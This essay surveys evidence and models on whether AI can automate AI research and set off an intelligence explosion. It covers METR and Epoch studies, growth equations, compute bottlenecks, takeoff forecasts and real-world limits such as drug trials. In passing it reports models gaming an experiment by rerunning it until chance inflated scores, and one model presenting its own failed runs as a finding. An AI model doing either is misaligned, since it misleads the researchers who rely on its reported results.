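METR ran the best-known experiment on AI and programmers in early 2025, though its result is now out of date. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

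Models have improved too much since then for the slowdown to be evidence about current tools. The mistaken self-assessments still matter because Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from the same kind of estimate. METR would also struggle to repeat the experiment, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI when it started a second trial later in 2025.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared people using different AI models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so this is the gain from one model to a later one, and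 the total gain from AI could be much larger. However, AI is strongest on tasks like this one, which have a single number to improve.

METR's most important measurement is of what research produces. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

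The estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

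This is much better evidence than lines of code, because a company could write eight times as much code without its models improving any faster. But it has two serious weaknesses. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it may miss slower progress elsewhere. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

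Anthropic's own estimate is close to METR's. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In a private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was slightly under 2, but it described a figure above 2 as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

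The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects a fast takeoff, concluded from METR's assessment that AI research is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The first claim can be roughly checked against the scenario, in which better algorithms supply half of AI progress and computing power supplies the other half. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving three times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone speeds up algorithmic progress about 2.6 times. The scenario reaches a speedup of 3 in January 2027, so Mowshowitz's claim is plausible. But METR's evidence is also consistent with an overall acceleration of 1.4, for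 which the same calculation gives a speedup of about 1.6, barely above the scenario's level for early 2026.

Doubling the speed of AI research is also very different from automating it. METR tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model in September, and its evaluation summary (METR, 2026) called the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, whose results people can check easily and reliably. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, which makes such judgements harder. Mythos Preview had already come close to the longest tasks METR could test.

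### When AI has to do the research alone

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own employees' jobs. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each result against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent.

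Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

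A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that a model can do two thirds of a researcher's job, as one failure from October shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that someone still has to find and fix every such mistake. But they also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model passes them makes the remaining work look more resistant to automation than the whole job is. The best score also rose by 17 percentage points within a month.

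Epoch's daily work is mostly analysis, so it is only a partial guide to whether AI can invent better AI. Narayanan described a more direct test in his keynote. His team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that researchers have solved in unpublished work, so the agents can't look up the answer. Those researchers then judge the agents' work. He has chosen fairly open-ended problems to test judgement and creativity, and said in July that he hoped to release detailed findings "very soon".

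Epoch has published early results from a test built on a similar idea. It asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training, and compared their results with a recent human paper that neither had seen. Each got 3,000 hours on AI chips. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human paper's gains after they adjusted for its slower training, and that it seemed to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, despite noting in their reasoning that this would inflate the results.

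Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did not match it either, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. This suggests that AI still has trouble executing research ideas as well as having them, which complicates both Narayanan's picture and Anthropic's. The result covers a single paper, and both companies have since released stronger models. It is still compatible with METR's finding, because a researcher who picks the problem and catches the mistakes can work much faster with an AI that would fail on its own. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly described GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted.

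### What the new proofs say about creativity

Narayanan doubts that AI will soon replace researchers, mainly because it does much better at verifiable tasks than at others. He calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". He allows for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but says that language models seem nowhere close to seeing surprising connections between unrelated problems the way scientists sometimes do. One explanation he offers is that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, which is why it helps to sleep on it, and that today's AI can't do this. He presents these ideas as hypotheses that still need testing.

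Within five months, AI had solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The conjecture dates from the late 1970s and concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, and computers can calculate the determinant efficiently, but the proofs show that no comparably efficient sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

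A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2, as Andreas Maier wrote that month. The AI found a faster method than any known before and showed that the exponent can't be 2.

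These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI is nowhere close to great feats of creativity. Mathematicians can check a finished proof, but they have no checklist for finding the idea that leads to one. If being checkable made a discovery uncreative, most of the famous human insights in mathematics would not count as creative either. In another result from that week, on finding the cheapest way to connect a network, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

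These mathematical results are much weaker evidence against Narayanan's distinction between verifiable and unverifiable tasks. When answers can be checked reliably, an AI can try many ideas and discard the bad ones, and developers can train it on its successes. So it may find a brilliant proof even if it is worse than a good mathematician at telling promising ideas from dull ones. People had also already decided that these problems were worth solving. Evidence from tasks without a reliable check is more mixed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, saw creativity and judgement in a video that Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt, but still found important areas where AI falls well behind people. Epoch's graders found the same models weakest where the work called for judgement.

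How much of AI research AI can automate depends on how much of the work can be reliably checked. Narayanan accepts that AI could greatly improve the speed and efficiency of models, because both are easy to measure. Anthropic goes further and argues that breakthrough ideas come years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do most of the work even if the argument about creativity remains unsettled. But many research results are harder to check than a proof, though not purely a matter of taste. A benchmark can score a new training method, for example, but the agents in Epoch's test raised their scores without finding a better method.

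## Whether automated AI research would set off an intelligence explosion

If AI took over all AI research, including the parts that are hard to check, progress would speed up, but it wouldn't necessarily keep speeding up. Each improvement gives a laboratory more AI labor for research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Whether progress accelerates or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

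### The growth equation

Economists compare the two effects with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is

*g* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. It is usually lower, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, the same effort produces growth only 71 percent as fast.

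While people do the research, *R* rises only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* makes *g* proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio λ/β, called the "returns to research", is above 1.

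The time *A* takes to double is inversely proportional to its growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last, and the eleventh takes a quarter as long as the first. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first, though physical limits would end the process long before that. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, and the eleventh takes four times as long as the first.

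These two cases are hard to tell apart early on. If the first doubling takes a month, the first three take 2.6 months in the accelerating case and 3.5 months in the slowing one.

The starting speed matters too. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months. They estimate that full automation would at first make this 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Applying their figures to the growth equation gives the time needed for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement:

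| λ − β | Starts 2 times faster | Starts 8 times faster | Starts 32 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.7 months | 2.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 0 | 15 months | 3.8 months | 0.9 months |
| −0.2 | 30 months | 7.6 months | 1.9 months |

Returns below 1 rule out an explosion but still allow a year of extremely fast progress. Ten doublings take 30 months at the recent pace. A loop that starts eight times faster completes them in under eight months, even as it slows down, but a slowing loop that starts only twice as fast saves no time.

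### Estimates of the returns to research

Outsiders can't observe λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growing research effort must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of new ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and effort growth, based on laboratory staff, at 0.86. These logarithmic rates, equivalent to multiplying efficiency by about 2.5 and staff by about 2.4 each year, give a ratio of 1.07.

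Tadepalli collected similar estimates from other researchers. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied computer vision and language models. The adjusted figure for computer vision comes from Davidson and Houlden.

| Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
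| Efficiency of recent AI models (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, adjusted for newer AI | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both acceleration and slowdown. Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above 1. But Ho and Whitfill consider this evidence only suggestive, because the data are weak and the equations may leave out something important. They think experiments are the best way forward.

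The adjusted estimate of 1.2 relies heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, an earlier figure for computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after a model's main training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be finding new methods for ever larger machines. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Each step is reasonable, but without the initial doubling the result would fall below 1.

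The growth equation also treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do slow down the research. If efficiency lags, the company has to spread the same AI labor over more tasks.

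Tadepalli estimates capability growth using METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 percent of the research work that still requires people. The estimated returns for capability are 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, 49 percent produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments.

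Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the loop already is. They assume returns of about 1 and measure capability with Epoch's index of benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as their own estimates suggest, their productivity would have risen by only about 9 percent per point.

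The effect may have changed recently in a way this average doesn't show. If productivity doubled over the last four of those points, it rose by about 19 percent per point, and the loop has already passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

All these calculations depend on how fast AI software becomes more efficient. Tadepalli found that knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Other estimates in the survey by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If research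 staff grows 2.4-fold a year, a threefold annual efficiency gain implies returns of about 1.3, and a sixfold gain about 2.

Those ratios may overstate the strength of the loop, because the estimates mostly concern the cost of training a model to a given level. The number of automated researchers a company can use depends instead on the cost of running a model, which Tadepalli uses as the main measure.

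Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in computing power can't explain. If they overestimated computing power, they probably underestimated algorithmic progress, and the returns to research may be higher than their figures imply.

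However, part of this progress may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that filtering training text is probably a one-time gain, while AI might help produce the data and exercises used in later training. How far the loop could run on its own depends partly on which kind of data contributed more.

### The compute bottleneck

Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. If a company can add AI researchers but not chips, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

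Economists describe this by splitting research effort *R* into research labor *L* and computing power *K*:

*R* = [½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1, and then *L* grows while *K* stays fixed. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks toward zero, leaving only the computing term, and *R* approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, so even unlimited research labor only doubles *R*. With ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32.

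| Research labor *L* | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

Small changes in ρ have large effects because the ceiling depends on 1/ρ as an exponent. Halving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 squares the ceiling, from 32 to 1,024. Once the ceiling stops *R* from rising, *g* falls in proportion to *A*^(−β), so progress slows down even if λ/β is above 1, the earlier condition for an explosion. With a negative ρ the acceleration always ends, and the size of ρ determines whether it ends almost at once or only after AI has improved enormously. If λ is below 1, the speed of progress also rises less than proportionally with effort. With λ = 0.6, for instance, 32 times the effort makes progress only 8 times faster.

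Estimates of ρ from other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI has cited a figure for American manufacturing equivalent to −0.4, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. But these estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two. As the table shows, most values of ρ give similar results even with ten times the labor. The results diverge only with the huge quantities of labor that automation would bring, which no industry has ever had.

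Forethought, a research organization, expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0 in AI research. One reason is that AI would supply smarter and faster researchers as well as more of them, while the economic estimates cover only changes in number. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips, and the company could switch to research that needs less computing. Finally, Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible in itself, given what AI researchers say they could do with unlimited help. This last reason rests on intuition, and a skeptic can accept the low ceiling.

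Skeptics also reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, so they become more expensive as the models grow. Forethought answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even as the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, by which it means a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing power combined with efficiency) within a year and without more hardware.

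In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing power and labor can substitute for each other in AI research. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how much computing power each company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If companies use much more of whichever input becomes cheaper, the two are easy to substitute.

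The results depended entirely on how they defined the computing input. When they used total research computing, labor could easily substitute for computing (ρ of about 0.6), with no ceiling on what more labor could achieve. When they used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, they found practically no substitution, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved, in which case human researchers could have set one off without automation.

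The study can't settle which definition is right. It has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues report a later estimate by Epoch that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over time, the study's estimates under both definitions could be wrong.

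Forethought's point about the past decade is good evidence against the most severe bottleneck, and so is Kaplan's account of models that advanced the frontier without enormous training runs. But total computing power kept growing throughout, so neither shows what would happen if that growth stopped. Some algorithmic improvements may help only on larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that the efficiency of a model's main training rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this reflects a basic property of the algorithms, a loop of AI improving AI on fixed hardware would slow down sooner than the historical figures suggest. Alternatively, researchers may have found better methods for large models because they were mostly building large models.

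If the software loop stalled, slower loops could still continue. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, consider AI that improves chip technology and eventually runs the whole chip supply chain. They expect these loops to start more gradually but think they could become very fast. More chips would also raise the limit on software research.

### Forecasts of takeoff speed

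Davidson and Houlden combine the starting speed, the returns to research and the distance to the physical limits of software to forecast how fast a takeoff would be. They estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

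Davidson and Houlden's forecasts assume that AI already does all the research, without estimating how likely that is. They set ρ to 0, which removes the ceiling that limited computing power could put on progress, and assume that no company pauses to check safety or legal risks. Their other assumptions are more cautious. They hold computing power constant, although it would probably keep growing, and assume that software supplied only half of recent progress. If it supplied more, as Kaplan's account suggests, the same gains in software would equal more years of overall progress.

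Davidson and Houlden calculate that the median forecast behind *AI 2027* amounts to about six years of progress in eight months. They give roughly a 20 percent chance to a faster takeoff, so that pace is aggressive by their standards but well within the range they consider possible.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has since changed its methods. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces AI progress from automated coding to automated "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and then to superintelligence. Better coding helps less and less along the way because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest takeoffs therefore usually require AI's research taste to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. This is the same comparison as the one between λ and β, but with better judgement in place of more researchers.

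In this model's simulations, some takeoffs last only a few months, while in others the loop stalls until more computing power arrives. With Lifland's settings, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year in 26 percent of simulations and within three years in 43 percent. According to the AI Futures Project, he raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and a possible shift to research that needs less computing. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, therefore gave about a 30 percent chance to a takeoff as fast as the one it describes, which takes less than a year.

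Forecasts of when takeoff might begin have moved back and forth. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but the median had moved later by the time they published. The December 2025 model then put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Most of that change came from better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less from new evidence. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier.

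The forecast shifts by years when its makers improve a formula, so its error margins should be wide, and widest for takeoff. Kokotajlo wrote for the AI Futures Project that he considers the new model the best available but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

Other forecasters expected much less acceleration. In a pilot study METR reported in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 percent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That finding is based on a different measure, but it makes those odds look low.

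### Gradual automation and steep curves

Narayanan and Kapoor base their doubts about a fast feedback loop in AI research on how researchers behave, not on growth equations. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI research may be such a field. The number of papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade. Companies have also become more secretive about their methods, which could slow the field further.

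In the growth equation, this kind of herding would lower λ. A million copies of one model may all favor the same ideas, so most of them would add little. Epoch's tests, in which models recycled existing ideas, make the worry more concrete. But the historical data used to estimate the returns already reflect human herding, so those estimates would fall only if AIs herded more than humans do. Citations are also a poor measure of technical progress, since models can improve greatly while people keep citing the same papers. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could hold back AI research, as it could any other activity.

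The 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement* raises another doubt, that friction weakens the loop. In the growth equation so far, doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Suppose instead that friction absorbs some of the gain, so effort rises only in proportion to *A*^θ, where θ (theta) is less than 1. Progress then accelerates only if θ times the returns, λ/β, is above 1. With returns of 1.2, θ has to be above 0.83, so each doubling of efficiency must raise research effort by more than about 78 percent. With returns of 2, the threshold is about 41 percent. If the true returns are close to 1, even modest friction prevents an explosion.

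Progress could slow because AI helps with only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50 percent efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and to produce "growth spurts" that stall once other parts of the system limit further gains. AI could also get rapidly better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities improve slowly. Such a feedback loop would produce impressive benchmark results but much less change in the economy.

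Both sides expect the automation of AI research to be gradual, but the AI Futures Project expects the curve to become very steep. Even if automation rises steadily, most of the acceleration can come near the end. Suppose AI can do half of all research work almost instantly, and this share rises by ten percentage points a year. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up rises from 2 to 2.5 times in the first year. It doubles from 5 to 10 times when the share goes from 80 to 90 percent, and automating the final ten percent removes the limit.

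In practice, AI research might be automated gradually. The last tasks could take much longer to automate than the earlier ones, and AI would use up many of the easy improvements before it could do every task. Davidson and Houlden simulated a gradual rise from present-day AI to full automation, with progress accelerating along the way. They still found that AI could easily progress more than three times as fast as it has recently, averaged over a year. Gradual automation may give people more warning, but progress could still become too fast for them to keep up.

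## Whether more capable AI could overcome limits outside the laboratory

A fast loop of automated research inside an AI company would improve its models, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better models could remove the bottlenecks outside the company. If they are right, the world would change slowly even if the takeoff their opponents expect happened.

### Four kinds of progress

In the July 2026 keynote he published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan criticized the idea that self-improvement leads almost automatically to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then to superintelligence. He compared AI researchers to explorers who have a single name for all the islands of Hawaii, which is enough from far away but causes confusion as they get close. He distinguished four kinds of progress, splitting AGI in two because some people use the term for AI that thinks like a person and others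 for AI that can do valuable work.

| Kind of progress | What it means | What Narayanan expects |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI builds its own successor | Possible in a laboratory, mainly for things that are easy to measure, such as speed |
| Humanlike AI | An AI has a wide range of human mental abilities, including creativity | Still a very long way off |
| Economically transformative AI | An AI can do a wide range of valuable work | Already here, but its effects will take a couple of decades |
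| Superintelligence | An AI far surpasses people | Impossible at some tasks; at most others, people who use AI can stay ahead |

Narayanan claims that none of the four implies any other. A model could make its successors faster and cheaper without making them creative. Today's models could transform the economy without improving, once companies had made them reliable, given them the unwritten knowledge of each profession and persuaded governments to change rules that forbid their use. He thinks no single milestone would bring the economic rewards to whoever reached it first, so he rejects the comparison between AGI and the Manhattan Project.

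The logic is sound, but it doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's argument, which only needs self-improvement to make the other three much more likely, not to guarantee them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in a footnote to their guide in AI as Normal Technology, where they say that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. How much more likely depends on the extent to which better AI could loosen each external limit.

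### What a new cancer drug needs

Narayanan's main example is medicine, where he says clinical trials are the main obstacle to curing cancer. He gives a figure of 10 to 15 years, but drug companies usually use that figure for the whole path from early laboratory work to approval, so some of that time goes to steps where AI could help directly.

| Step | What faster reasoning could shorten | What still has to happen |
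|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the cancer cell | Reading past research and finding patterns in genetic data | Experiments that confirm the target matters |
| Designing a molecule | Most of the design work | Chemists make and test the best candidates |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Choosing tests and interpreting results | Cells and animals take time to react |
| Early trials | Choosing doses and suitable patients | Small groups of patients take the drug while doctors watch for side effects |
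| Large trials | Planning, finding patients and analyzing data | Doctors treat hundreds or thousands of patients and follow them, often for years |
| Approval | Preparing and checking the application | Officials judge the evidence and take responsibility |

Suppose a drug takes 12 years: four before the first patient receives it, seven in trials and one in review. If AI cut the first stage to six months and the review to one month, the drug would still take more than seven and a half years because the trials would be no shorter, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

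But this calculation leaves out the drugs that fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a company has to test ten on average to get one approved. If AI chose candidates well enough for half to succeed, the company would need to test only two. Each drug would still spend years in trials, but the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments.

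A better drug also needs a smaller trial. Let *h* be the death rate among patients on the new drug divided by the death rate among patients on the old one. A trial with two equal groups needs about

42 / (ln *h*)²

deaths to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of proof. If the new drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, *h* is 0.75 and the trial needs about 510 deaths. If the drug halves the death rate, about 90 are enough. An AI that found much more effective drugs would therefore shorten trials without changing a single rule. It still couldn't make a side effect that takes five years to develop appear in one.

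Narayanan is right that nobody can cure cancer by computation alone, and that each drug would still take years. But the cancer example doesn't show that AI's total effect would be small, because many better drugs could go through trials at the same time.

### Whether AI could change the rules

Trials take as long as they do partly because of human choices, and Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence to help cut the red tape. Governments can move faster when they want to. In 2020, companies took COVID-19 vaccines from a published genetic sequence to emergency authorization in under a year. They overlapped steps that are normally done one after another and enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers at once.

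Regulators could speed up cancer drugs too, for instance by accepting evidence that tumors shrink, as they already do for some drugs, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. But the vaccine trials ended quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A trial of a drug meant to stop a slow-growing cancer from returning can't produce results that fast under any rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more intelligence would do much to reform institutions. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems caused by not modernizing it have become obvious. A cleverer plan doesn't help much when the difficulty is getting many organizations to act together. They also want some of the limits to stay. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that societies probably won't,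 and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people.

That makes the premise partly a recommendation. If a limit exists because people choose to keep it, they can also choose to remove it, so Alexander's argument depends heavily on how well an AI could persuade them to do so.

### Learning from less data

Other limits come from the time it takes to gather experience. Alexander attributes AI's slow progress at driving to poor data efficiency, meaning that it learns little from a given amount of experience. By contrast, he says, some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He expects data efficiency to improve along with other AI skills and sees no reason for it to stop at the human level, since people differ enormously in how fast they learn.

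He applies the same reasoning to knowledge about society, which Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can extend only through slow and costly experiments. When he wrote in mid-2025, people were having a few hundred million conversations with ChatGPT every day. An AI that learned efficiently enough might discover a lot about society from those conversations alone.

A teenager starts driving lessons having already spent some sixteen years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. A general-purpose AI could also bring knowledge from elsewhere to a new task, so this earlier learning weakens the example less than it seems to.

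Random variation is harder to overcome. The cancer trial needs 510 deaths because patients differ so much that, with fewer deaths, chance could easily hide or imitate the drug's effect. Even a perfect statistician would need about as many, unless it already understood the biology well enough to predict the result. Conversations are limited as data for a different reason, which is that they show what people say but not what would happen if a government changed a tax. Better data efficiency could therefore reduce the time it takes to learn a skill like driving much more than the time it takes to test a drug or a policy.

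### Intelligence, power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that this must make AI more powerful than people, because they think what people can do depends more on their knowledge and tools than on their biology. Human bodies and brains have barely changed since prehistory, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate. In his keynote, Narayanan said that we would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past, because we have much more learning and better tools. On this view, better AI also increases human ability.

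Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks that require great speed. A chess player who has a strong program can hardly do better than play the move it recommends. But they believe that few real tasks are like chess. Where people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

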